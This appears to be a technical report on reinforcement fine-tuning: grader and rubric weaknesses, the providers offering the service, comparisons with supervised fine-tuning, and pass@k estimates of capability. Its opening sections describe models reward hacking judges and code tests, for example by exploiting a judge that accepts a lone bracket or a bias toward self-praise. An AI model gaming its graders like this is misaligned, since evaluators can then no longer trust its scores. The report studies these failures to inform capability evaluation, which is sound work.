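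Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model after planting the shortcuts in its supervised training data. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge in 12 of 21 runs, and each time it began with the shortcut that had the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that shortcut in only 6 of the 12. The model never exploited the judge in runs on easy problems. On a hard problem, an accepted shortcut is often the only success in its group, so its advantage is about 2.6 times as large as on an easy one. Inability arguments concern tasks on which the model rarely succeeds, so an evaluator who uses RFT to look for a hidden ability should expect shortcuts to compete with it.

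Shortcuts were very rare unless planted. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model contained one, and the runs without planted shortcuts showed no hacking in 300 steps, though larger models and longer runs may behave differently. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was also a poor guide to how easily a model could exploit it. One judge was right 97.9% of the time, but the model exploited it with shortcuts in all three of its hard runs. Another was right 93.3% of the time and was exploited in one. The more accurate judge accepted a lone opening bracket as a correct answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

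Code graders have weaknesses too. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared whether a model's answers passed the tests with whether they were mathematically correct. The model learned to reward hack when only 1% of the examples in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) showed it, and the behavior resurfaced in later reinforcement learning. Customers who begin with SFT on another model's answers could introduce reward hacking this way. *EvalSafetyGap* also cites a tool-use benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a variant trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The comparison covers one family of models, so it is only suggestive.

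### Rubrics for tasks without an exact checker

Many tasks have no single correct output. For these, a customer can write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good attempt should meet, and have a model judge whether an attempt meets each one. The reward is the share of criteria met, and some criteria may count more than others.

Scale AI, a company that sells training data, used this approach to train Qwen2.5-14B as an agent on 3,000 tasks involving tools such as calendars, email and customer databases (Dumitru, Rane and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*). In one sample task, the model had to find the change in the number of billing complaints between two periods, a particular employee's last login and an average feedback rate. In the attempt that Scale published, it traced the employee, gave a wrong figure for the complaints and never found the feedback rate. An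 all-or-nothing check would score this attempt 0, while a rubric can give credit for the steps the model got right.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each item, and the reward was the share of essential items passed, so 3 out of 5 earned 0.6. Dumitru and colleagues say that more than 85% of attempts did not fully solve the task, so rewarding only complete success would have given the model little to learn from. On MCP Atlas, a benchmark of tool use that also scores by rubric, training raised the model's pass rate from 7.7% to 17.3% at the 0.75 mark and from 15.8% to 31.9% at the 0.5 mark. The trained model also repeated fewer calls and more often detected that it had finished. RFT can therefore work without an exact checker, which widens the range of tasks that outsiders can train for, possibly including some dangerous ones.

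A weak judge can wrongly credit answers much more often than a strong one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions. Every 25 steps, they asked three frontier models whether the answers really met the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, the share of these criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards. Typical mistakes were accepting an answer that met half of a two-part criterion or was merely on topic. GPT-4o mini is one of the judges OpenAI allows in RFT, and its low price makes it attractive.

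Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, also used GPT-4o mini as the judge when training a model with 8 billion parameters. The model's score on a medical benchmark climbed to 72% with the training judge, but with a stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much, it peaked at 31.2% and then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. Leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step makes any one shortcut less reliable. This raised the stronger judge's late scores by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science, though they still declined somewhat after their peak.

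The stronger judges in these experiments can also be wrong. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided some of that uncertainty by adding a known bias to a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 42.8 on the HealthBench medical benchmark before training, 47.4 after training with the ordinary judge and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. Two of the eight combinations of bias and task led to no hacking, perhaps because the model rarely produced the favoured feature. When an evaluator trains a model and it fails to improve or gets worse, the cause may therefore be the grader rather than a limit of the model.

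A better judge can't make up for something the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even after training with the stronger judge, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who saw no rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Scale's tool-use result may have the same problem, because rubrics supplied both the training reward and the test score. But its criteria were often concrete, such as finding a particular record, which makes it harder to satisfy the rubric without giving a better answer.

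## Services and open recipes that customers can use

By December 2026, few outsiders could run reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) on a leading closed model (one whose parameters stay with its developer), but any paying customer could run it on dozens of open-weight models. OpenAI has shut down the only model that its public guide offered for RFT. Other companies rent out the computers and software for training open-weight models, and people with their own hardware can train them with free software.

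### OpenAI's service, 2024 to 2027

OpenAI widened access to RFT until 2025 and began to withdraw it in spring 2026.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Who could start an RFT job afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Opened a limited alpha | Selected organisations |
| May 2025 | Released RFT on o4-mini | Any verified organisation |
| 7 May 2026 | Closed fine-tuning to newcomers | Organisations that had fine-tuned a model before |
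| 2 July 2026 | Closed fine-tuning to inactive customers | Those that had also used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days |
| 23 October 2026 | Shut down o4-mini | No one, on any publicly listed model |
| 6 January 2027 | Will end new fine-tuning jobs of every kind | No one |

OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it would shut down o4-mini, and every copy customers had tuned from it, that October. *Deprecations*, its public list of retirements, still gave the same date in August. By 18 November, OpenAI had dropped o4-mini from its list of upcoming shutdowns, which could mean that the shutdown had happened or that it had been postponed. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a migration guide for programmers from about 1 December, reports that o4-mini went offline on 23 October.

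OpenAI listed o4-mini as the only model that supports RFT, so existing customers lost RFT more than two months before the official end of fine-tuning. OpenAI also ran a private beta of RFT on GPT-5, but it will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, and tuned copies go offline with their base model.

TecAdmin gives 15 December 2026 as the last day for new fine-tuning jobs, three weeks earlier than the date OpenAI published in November. OpenAI may have brought the date forward, or TecAdmin may have made a mistake. The difference affects customers who use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but hardly matters for RFT now that o4-mini is no longer available.

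OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in its timeline, and nothing there suggests that it closed the service because it thought RFT was dangerous. In *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a customer who had received the announcement guessed that OpenAI was closing the service to save money.

If the accounting firm had tuned o4-mini on its 500 tax questions in June 2026, it could have used the result for about four months. OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Terra as the replacement, but its RFT guide covers only the o-series, so the firm could not have repeated the training on that model. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Otherwise the firm would lose the tuned model but keep its questions and grader, which it could use to train a different model with another provider.

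### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Foundry service and sets its own dates for retiring them. In February 2026, it extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers. It had already announced at its 2025 Build conference that it would keep fine-tuned models running after their base models retired. OpenAI's closure therefore doesn't automatically end RFT on Foundry.

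Microsoft was still expanding its RFT service while OpenAI was preparing to close its own. In April 2026, Microsoft let customers train o4-mini from 13 Azure regions, with more to follow, and added three GPT-4.1 models to those that customers could use as graders. In May, it listed RFT as generally available on o4-mini and in private preview, open to only some customers, on GPT-5. That list predates OpenAI's shutdown of o4-mini, so it is weak evidence of what Foundry customers can train in December. If the GPT-5 preview continues, a few outsiders can use RFT on a stronger closed model than any OpenAI publicly offered for it.

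Microsoft's endpoint graders, which score answers on a remote server, were also in private preview in May, and Microsoft had not published instructions for using them.

Amazon also offers RFT, through its Bedrock cloud service and for its own Nova models.

### Renting the machinery for open-weight models

OpenAI and Microsoft run the training themselves, and the customer supplies only the prompts, a grader and a few settings, such as how much computing to use for exploration. Newer services leave more of the work to the customer.

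Thinking Machines Lab sells one such service, called Tinker. The company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes how the customer writes the training loop, the program that decides what happens at each step, and runs it on any computer. The loop calls four functions on Tinker's servers to generate text from the model, calculate how the trainable weights should change, apply the change and save the state of the training.

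After the model generates answers, the customer's own code grades them and works out their advantages, which Tinker then uses to calculate the change to the model. The grader can therefore run wherever the customer likes, without the limits that OpenAI places on Python graders. The customer has to send Tinker the answers and their advantages, but not the grader.

Customers who write the training loop can also change the algorithm. They can sample 64 attempts at each task instead of 8, train on easier tasks first, or bring in a stronger model when every attempt fails, as Hou and colleagues did. Most known remedies for rare successes need this control. On a service that offers only a grader and a few settings, a customer whose model almost never succeeds can do little except write a better grader or choose different tasks.

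Tinker started in October 2025 with 14 text-only models from the Qwen and Llama families. Thinking Machines Lab has since added more than 20, from Qwen, Nemotron, Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and its own Inkling. The new models range from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and most accept images as well as text. Several were available on Tinker the day their developers released them. A developer who publishes a model's weights therefore can't count on any delay before outsiders start training it with RFT, even if the model is too large for most of them to run on their own hardware.

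Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses business data, opened a similar service called Cortex Training as a public preview in autumn 2026. It offers models from families such as Qwen, GLM, Nemotron, Gemma and DeepSeek. The customer's script controls the training loop, while Snowflake manages the processors. Customers can train all of a model's weights or only a small added set (LoRA).

Snowflake offers methods besides RFT, including SFT and continued pretraining, which trains a model on a large body of new text. A customer could use continued pretraining to give a model knowledge it lacks, then SFT to train it on examples of good answers, and finally RFT to make it reliable. An evaluator who tests RFT alone could therefore underestimate what such a customer can achieve.

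ResolveAI, a company that builds agents to investigate software failures, says in Snowflake's product announcement that its training jobs on long tasks use hundreds to more than a thousand processors. This is a customer testimonial, but it suggests the service is meant for much more than small trials.

| Service | Models open to RFT | Who writes the training loop | Where the tuned weights stay | Position as of |
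|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None on the public list since o4-mini shut down | OpenAI | With OpenAI | 18 November 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry | o4-mini, and GPT-5 in private preview | Microsoft | In Foundry, where the customer deploys them | 22 May 2026 |
| Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab | Open-weight models from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters | The customer | Tinker stores the checkpoints | 15 October 2026 |
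| Cortex Training, from Snowflake | Open-weight models from several families | The customer, often with an open-source framework | In Snowflake's managed environment | 3 November 2026 |
| Free software on the customer's own hardware | Any open-weight model the hardware can hold | The customer, with an open-source library | With the customer | December 2026 |

A provider that holds the tuned weights can switch the model off, as OpenAI did with every tuned copy of o4-mini. This gives the provider much less control when the starting model is open-weight. If Snowflake closed the accounting firm's account, the firm could download the same starting model, rent computers elsewhere and repeat the training with the same questions and grader. It would lose time and money but could end up with much the same model.

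### A training loop in one notebook

Snowflake's tutorial *Tinker RL Fine-Tuning on GSM8K Math* shows how little code a customer has to write. It trains a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to solve school mathematics problems, and the whole procedure fits in one notebook, a document that combines text with runnable code.

The loop takes 100 problems at each of 10 steps and samples 4 answers to each from the model, for a total of 4,000 rollouts. The grader reads the number in a marked box at the end of the answer, or the last number in the text if there is no box. An answer within 0.001 of the correct number earns a reward of 1, and any other answer earns 0. For each problem, the code subtracts the average reward of the four answers from each answer's reward. It skips problems whose four answers all scored the same and sends the rest to Tinker for the update.

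Snowflake calls the algorithm GRPO, but its code leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Customers of a service such as OpenAI's can't make even this small change. Snowflake also uses groups of four, which are smaller than those in the earlier examples. If the model solved a problem 5% of the time, 19% of groups of four would contain at least one success, compared with 34% of groups of eight. Groups of four are fine for school mathematics, on which small models already do fairly well, but a customer would want larger groups for tasks the model rarely solves.

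A short grader like this one can also easily reward the wrong thing. The tutorial limits each answer to 256 tokens, so some answers will stop mid-calculation, before the model has boxed a result. The grader then uses the last number in the text, and if that number happens to match, the unfinished answer gets full marks. This probably won't happen often enough to matter on these problems.

The tutorial then compares the small tuned model with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 50 problems, with one answer to each. If a model gets 80% right, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, so the test can show only roughly whether the small model has caught up. The notebook is useful mainly as a template. To apply it to the accounting firm's work, someone would replace the mathematics problems with tax questions and rewrite the grader, which is only a few lines long.

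### Free libraries and shared environments

Customers who don't want to write their own training loop can start from a public library. Snowflake supports TRL, veRL, SkyRL and PrimeRL. Hugging Face maintains TRL, which includes GRPO and accepts the grader as a Python function. The libraries handle the parts that people find hardest to write, such as updating the copy of the model that generates answers to match the copy being trained.

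The same library can often run on rented or private machines. Snowflake's research team builds its software-engineering agents with PrimeRL and uses Cortex Training as the back end, which does the heavy computing. Snowflake has also published the code of that back end as Arctic Platform. A customer who starts on one service can therefore move much of the work to another, and a refusal by any single provider is less likely to stop them.

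Thinking Machines Lab also keeps a public collection of finished recipes called the Tinker cookbook. The recipes cover mathematics, programming, agents that search for information, forecasting, image classification and interaction between several agents, and some came from users' own projects. The lab writes the documentation for coding agents as well as for people, so a customer can ask an AI system to set up the training.

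Researchers at MIT developed self-distillation fine-tuning, in which expert examples guide a model as it learns from its own answers. Thinking Machines Lab now offers the method in the cookbook and reports that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 42.9% on a test of tool use before training, 63.2% after SFT and 70.6% after self-distillation. The method has no grader, so these scores don't measure RFT, but its inclusion in the cookbook shows that outsiders can get training methods beyond plain SFT soon after researchers publish them.

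Environments are harder to share than algorithms because each one is tied to a task. NVIDIA's NeMo Gym gives customers a common structure for building them, and Cortex Training connects to OpenHands, a platform for software agents, so customers can train a model inside the agent that will use it. The Tinker recipes mostly cover subjects where checking an answer is easy and harmless. Someone with an unusual task can reuse the training code but still has to write the grader, collect the tasks and build any environment the model needs.

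### Closed and open-weight models

In May 2025, verified organisations could run RFT on o4-mini, which OpenAI had released only weeks earlier. OpenAI then released GPT-5 and several successors without adding any of them to the public service. o4-mini was 18 months old when OpenAI shut it down. Access to RFT on OpenAI's best models had therefore narrowed well before the company closed the platform.

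Access to RFT on open-weight models grew over the same period. Tinker more than doubled its list of models in a year and now includes some with a trillion parameters. Snowflake also became a provider, with a preview.

How much this shift matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The companies that sell the training describe the gap as small. Snowflake calls open-weight models "increasingly competitive with frontier models", and Thinking Machines Lab reports that business customers have trained models that beat frontier models at the customers' own tasks, such as financial judgment and hardware design. Both companies have a commercial reason to make the gap look small, and neither gives its size. Thinking Machines Lab's comparison is also between models trained for one task and general models that were not, so it is evidence of what fine-tuning can add on a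 narrow task but weak evidence of how the models compared beforehand.

A developer who wants to know when outsiders will have a comparable model to train further with RFT needs to know how far open-weight models trail closed ones on the skills that the dangerous task requires. A general benchmark averages over many skills. If open-weight models trail by six months on general benchmarks, a closed model that falls just short of a dangerous capability in January might have an open-weight equivalent by July. But the gap might be only two months in programming and more than a year in planning laboratory work, so the equivalent could arrive earlier or later depending on the task.

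A developer of a closed model can argue that outsiders can't run RFT on it, as long as neither the developer nor a partner offers that service. The argument depends on a business decision. OpenAI opened RFT to any verified organisation and within a year was turning newcomers away, and it could reverse course just as quickly. A developer that releases the weights can't make this argument, because it no longer decides who trains the model.

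## Gains compared with supervised fine-tuning

Direct comparisons of reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) have produced very different results. Reinforcement learning scored 50 points out of 100 lower than SFT in one experiment and 14 points higher in another. An evaluator who has already tried SFT on a dangerous task needs to know which result better predicts how much RFT could still add.

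### What each method needs

SFT needs good worked answers. If the accounting firm's staff have no time to write them, the firm can get them from a better model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, another of its customer guides, describes how to collect a large model's responses, keep the good ones and fine-tune a smaller model on them. This works only if some larger model can already do the task.

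Jiang and colleagues note that SFT depends heavily on the quality of the examples and that small errors can compound. If the tuned model makes a mistake that no accountant made, it has to continue from a point that none of the examples covered, where another mistake is more likely.

RFT needs only tasks and a way to score answers, so customers can use it where people can recognise a good answer but can't produce one. For example, if a company wants a program to run twice as fast, a timer can score the model's attempts even if no programmer has managed to speed it up.

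RFT also suits reasoning models such as o4-mini, which generate long, private reasoning before they answer. OpenAI doesn't show customers the full reasoning, so they can't collect it as training data. An accountant couldn't write a good substitute, because a tidy solution lacks the false starts and repeated checks of a model's reasoning. With RFT, the model generates the reasoning itself and the grader scores the result, so training can improve reasoning that the customer never sees. Customers can see the reasoning of open-weight models, and can use a strong one to generate demonstrations.

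Supervised fine-tuning can also show the model something it would never have produced by itself, while a grader only scores attempts the model has already made. Suppose a tax rate changed in April and the model knows only the old one. A single worked answer can supply the new rate, but a grader would mark every attempt wrong, and the model would learn nothing from the scores. *Build Hour*, an apparently automated write-up of a talk by OpenAI staff, similarly advises customers to add missing facts through the prompt or a search tool, and to use RFT when the model knows the facts but applies them unreliably.

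According to *Build Hour*, RFT can work with tens or hundreds of examples. A customer with 100 good questions and no worked answers may therefore be able to use RFT but not SFT.

### A task that demonstrations nearly solved

Sagtani and Garg measured how much reinforcement learning adds after a model has learned from demonstrations. A program generates the tasks in their benchmark on faulty computing jobs, so it can also supply a perfect answer to each one. They started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a post-trained model with 3 billion parameters, and had 1,200 training tasks with answers.

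In a pilot, one pass of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the demonstrations raised the average score on the harder tasks from 0.311 to 0.785, while 15 steps of GRPO raised it only to 0.314. Sagtani and Garg then changed their main question to what GRPO adds after SFT. Before running the full experiment, they wrote down this question, how they would test it, and how strongly they would word each possible result. They also kept a GRPO-only group in case 15 steps had been too few.

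| Training | Harder tasks | Tasks with changed wording and new variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| SFT, two passes through 1,200 demonstrations | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| The same SFT, then 60 steps of GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |
| 60 steps of GRPO alone | 0.325 | 0.370 |

On the harder set of the task types chosen in advance for the main test, adding GRPO after SFT raised the score by 0.22 points out of 100. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.06 to 0.51, so the gain could be zero. On the changed tasks the gain was 0.33 points, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.68. The SFT model was 17.2 points short of a perfect score on the harder tasks, so GRPO had room to improve it. The models with and without GRPO scored differently on only 17 of those 200 tasks.

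The finished model scored about 52 points higher than the original after a procedure that ended in reinforcement learning, but nearly all of that gain came from the demonstrations.

The conditions favoured SFT, which had 1,200 perfect answers to learn from. Few customers have that many, and experts' answers to real problems contain mistakes and disagreements. GRPO's training was also short. At 16 prompts a step, its 60 steps covered 960 prompts, fewer than the 1,200 training tasks, while SFT went through every demonstration twice. A larger model could also change the result, as Sagtani and Garg acknowledge. The changed tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so they are an easy test of whether the skill carries over to new problems.

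### Studies in which reinforcement learning did better

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) is the usual starting point for the view that reinforcement learning generalizes better than SFT. Chu and colleagues trained models on an arithmetic card game and a real-world navigation task, then tested them with new written rules and visually different images. Models trained by reinforcement learning coped with the changes, while those trained by SFT tended to memorize the training data and struggled. SFT was still useful as a first stage because it made the answer format stable enough for reinforcement learning to work.

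*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gap between supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning on ordinary benchmarks. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model that has only had pretraining, on either 5,000 worked mathematics solutions to copy or 5,000 mathematics problems with a program to check the answers.

| Test | Before training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
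|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 71.6 | 65.8 | 79.8 |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 43.4 | 10.1 | 43.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 62.2 | 82.9 |
| AIME (very hard mathematics) | 7.7 | 14.8 | 14.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse at mathematics, which it was meant to improve, except on the hardest problems, where it did slightly better than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on mathematics also raised the model's programming score by 24 points, although the training contained almost no programming.

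Both training sets had 5,000 items, but the comparison was not fully even. The solutions that the SFT model copied came from a different collection of problems. The SFT model also read its 5,000 solutions three times, while the other model produced and learned from about 61,000 answers of its own.

In another run, Yin and colleagues trained on ordinary chat requests, using a reward model with no access to correct answers, and the score on MATH500 still rose to 79.2. So most of the gain didn't depend on practising mathematics or checking answers. The training probably brought out general habits, such as reasoning carefully before answering, that a purely pretrained model hasn't developed. Models released to customers usually have those habits already, so the same training would probably improve them less.

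In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) tested whether the gain from reinforcement learning comes only from training a model to repeat its own correct answers. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that solved 62.6% of new mathematics problems. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem, kept up to eight correct ones and trained the model to copy them. Its score rose by almost 11 points on the training problems but only to 63.4% on new ones. Reinforcement learning raised the same model's score on new problems to 74.8%.

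They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on correct answers written by the model trained with reinforcement learning. The copy reached 74.2% through SFT alone, almost the whole gain. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the answers better to learn from. The reason wasn't obvious, because the answers hadn't become longer and showed no more signs of self-checking. An outsider who can get answers from a model that someone else trained this way may not need to run reinforcement learning.

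The advantage is smaller in some other fields. *Learning Domain Knowledge in Multimodal Large Language Models through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a 3-billion-parameter model trained to classify satellite images from very few labelled examples. With one example per category, average accuracy rose from 16.0% to 16.8% with SFT and 17.4% with an existing form of RFT. With eight examples, SFT reached 25.5% and RFT reached 28.5%. RFT was ahead at every number of examples they tried, but both models still misclassified more than 70% of the images. Cao and colleagues then extended RFT to use the fact that a satellite image shows the same place when rotated, and their method reached 32.3%. Building this knowledge into the training therefore mattered about as much as the choice between SFT and RFT.

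*Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning consistently beat SFT at translating legal texts. It also cites Med-RLVR, an earlier study of medical multiple-choice questions, in which reinforcement learning was 8 points more accurate than SFT on unfamiliar questions.

To give SFT an advantage, *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) used demonstrations from GPT-OSS-120B, a 120-billion-parameter model, while the judge in the reinforcement learning had only 20 billion parameters. SFT made the model worse at mathematics. *Soft-SVeRL* attributes this to fine-tuning on narrow material, which can overwrite abilities the model already had.

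### Giving SFT more and better data

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that many of these comparisons gave SFT too little to learn from. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and tested them on mathematics and twelve benchmarks in other subjects. For the 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised the average mathematics score from 42.7 to 50.9 and the average on the other benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8.

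They then trained SFT models on one correct answer to each problem. These models matched reinforcement learning on mathematics but did worse in the other subjects. In those subjects, answers from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, were less useful than answers from the copy trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps because the copy's answers were closer to what the starting model would write. The best mixture took 70% of its answers from the copy and 30% from Qwen3-14B.

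Reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem, so Hou, Zhang and colleagues increased the SFT data to match. With about 39,000 correct answers, as many as reinforcement learning had used, SFT came close to it in the other subjects. Adding about 98,000 answers with wrong results brought SFT level with reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest this is because wrong answers often contain correct steps worth learning. When they also mixed the sources, with 90% of the answers from the copy and 10% from Qwen3-14B, SFT did better than reinforcement learning.

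To explain this, they had a language model label the methods used in the answers and found 138, most of them rare. Larger sets of answers covered more of the rare methods, and the tuned models later used those methods on unfamiliar problems. A single answer per problem mostly shows the model the common methods.

Most of the answers in the best-performing mixture came from a model trained with reinforcement learning, so someone had to run reinforcement learning first to produce it. The study shows that SFT can reproduce the gains of reinforcement learning, but an evaluator with a few hundred expert solutions would be working under very different conditions.

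Answer format may also explain some of the gap in the other subjects. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the model trained on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1%, while the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 45.7%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the first model was probably giving answers that the scoring program couldn't read. A difference caused by format matters to a customer, but it is weak evidence of what either model knows.

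*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reported that plain SFT can match or exceed reinforcement learning on unfamiliar problems when it has suitable data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) examines why results differ between studies. Chu and colleagues didn't train their SFT models on long worked reasoning, and other researchers stopped SFT early. Many studies also measure whether a model keeps its old abilities rather than whether it gains new ones, so SFT's tendency to damage other skills counts heavily against it. That damage matters less to someone who wants a model for one harmful purpose.

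### What customers and outside testers reported

OpenAI's evidence for RFT consists mainly of customer results. VentureBeat listed the results OpenAI had highlighted when the company opened the service to verified organisations.

| Customer | Task | Reported result | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accordance | Tax analysis | 39% better accuracy, and ahead of all leading models on tax benchmarks | Starting accuracy not given |
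| SafetyKit | Content moderation | F1 score up from 86% to 90% | The earlier score |
| Ambience Healthcare | Assigning medical codes | 12 points better | Physicians |
| Harvey | Extracting citations from legal documents | F1 score up 20%, and as accurate as GPT-4o | Starting score not given |
| Milo | Complicated scheduling | 25 points more often correct | Starting score not given |
| Runloop | Code for the payment company Stripe's interface | 12% better | Starting score not given |

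For SafetyKit, the F1 score combines the share of flagged items that break the rules with the share of rule-breaking items that the model flags.

These are company claims about customers that OpenAI chose to present, and none of them includes an SFT baseline. Accordance might have gained as much from SFT on worked tax solutions as it did from a grader, but the published figures aren't enough to tell. The size of its gain is also unclear. If the model had started at 50% accuracy, a 39% improvement could mean 69.5% or 89%, depending on whether the improvement is relative or in percentage points. *Build Hour* says Accordance measured its gain on an outside tax benchmark, which is better evidence than a test of its own.

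SafetyKit's figure is clearer because it includes both scores. In a later customer story, OpenAI (2025) credits RFT with improving SafetyKit's results "beyond default models" but doesn't report RFT's contribution separately. The story's headline accuracy of more than 95% is for a whole system that also uses GPT-5 and GPT-4.1.

In *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?*, Jesson compared RFT with supervised fine-tuning on three tasks. Jesson ran the test for TensorZero, a company that makes software for building applications on language models.

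RFT with 10 examples improved the model at extracting names of people and places from text, but SFT with the full training set of 127 examples did better and cost less than one hundredth as much. On terminal tasks, such as compiling software and configuring servers, RFT improved the model significantly after two training conversations, while SFT made the results worse. On customer service, SFT did better than RFT, which made the model worse than before training.

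Jesson applied RFT to o4-mini and SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model. The training sets were also tiny. Still, the pattern is plausible. Extracting names correctly depends mostly on following a format and knowing how to treat edge cases, which examples show directly. A terminal task has many possible solutions, and a test program can check whether one worked.

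### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the demonstrations used for SFT. SFT did very well in Sagtani and Garg's study, which had perfect demonstrations for exactly the tasks it tested. It did badly in Yin and colleagues' study, which used solutions to other problems, and in Kim and colleagues' study, which used the model's own successes and so contained nothing the model couldn't already write. Hou, Zhang and colleagues moved SFT from behind reinforcement fine-tuning to ahead of it by changing only the source and number of the answers.

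The number of attempts used in reinforcement learning also varied widely. Sagtani and Garg's run produced 7,680 attempts in 60 steps. Yin and colleagues also ran 60 steps at the same learning rate, but with 1,024 attempts in each, eight times as many in total. Hou, Zhang and colleagues used about 138,000. Sagtani and Garg's run was short compared with those in studies where reinforcement learning did well. However, the tasks and models differed, so more attempts might not have made GRPO succeed in their experiment.

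The starting models differed too. Yin and colleagues started with models that had only been pretrained, as did Hou, Zhang and colleagues, and such models have a lot to gain from any competent post-training. Sagtani and Garg's model had already had some post-training. The models an outsider would choose in late 2026 have usually had extensive reinforcement learning from their developers, so the outsider only has skill at the particular task left to add.

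Which method helps more also depends on whether the model's errors vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose the accounting firm's model makes arithmetic slips on one kind of tax question and gets four of eight attempts right. RFT can make the correct attempts more common, while a worked answer adds less because the model already knows the method. On another kind of question, the model applies an outdated rule every time. RFT then has no correct attempts to reinforce, but a few worked answers can teach the new rule.

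SFT tends to remove consistent errors. Sagtani and Garg think GRPO added so little after SFT because most of the remaining errors were also consistent. They predict that GRPO would add more where the remaining errors vary between attempts, but they haven't yet tested this. *Build Hour* applies the same idea by suggesting that customers run the model several times on each question and look for questions where the best score is high and the average is low.

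### When RFT gives the larger gain

RFT is likely to improve a model more than supervised fine-tuning when people can check an answer but can't demonstrate how to get it, or when they have only a handful of examples. Even then, the model has to succeed some of the time, its errors have to vary, and the customer has to be able to run many thousands of attempts. RFT also has an advantage if the tuned model will face problems unlike those in training, although a very large and varied set of demonstrations can remove that advantage.

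SFT is likely to give the larger gain when there are many good demonstrations of the task, when the model keeps making the same mistake, or when it lacks a fact or a method. Judging by Sagtani and Garg's run, SFT is the safer choice with fewer than about ten thousand attempts. Demonstrations from a stronger model can also give the weaker model knowledge it lacks, which scores can't do.

An outsider can use both SFT and RFT. Jiang and colleagues found that researchers increasingly combine them, most often by using SFT first and then RFT. SFT can lift a model from never succeeding to succeeding occasionally, and RFT can then make the successes more frequent. Even a small gain from SFT, such as a rise from 0% to 2%, can therefore matter more than its size suggests.

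An evaluator who gets a low score from SFT on a dangerous task should therefore ask how good the demonstrations were. In fields with few experts, where much of the knowledge is secret or unwritten, the demonstrations are unlikely to be as good as Sagtani and Garg's. The evaluator can also run the tuned model 20 or 50 times on each task. If it fails in the same way every time, RFT with the same tasks probably won't add much, but if it sometimes succeeds, the SFT result underestimates what a grader could bring out.

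In the controlled studies, the models with a stated size have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, while outsiders can now rent RFT on open-weight models with a trillion. A larger model may need fewer demonstrations because it already knows more, which would help SFT. It may also succeed occasionally at more of the tasks, which would give RFT more successes to reinforce. It is unclear which effect is stronger at that size, and developers who test their largest models with SFT alone are assuming that the first one is.

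## Whether the gains are limited by what the base model can already do

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) makes a model more likely to give answers it already produces some of the time, but researchers disagree about whether it can also add new abilities. If it can't, an evaluator could estimate what RFT might achieve by giving the base model many attempts at each dangerous task and counting the tasks it solves at least once. Otherwise, that count would be too low.

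### Success in k attempts

Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is the single-attempt score. As with a group of rollouts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate per attempt. A model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is only 6%.

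| Success rate on each attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
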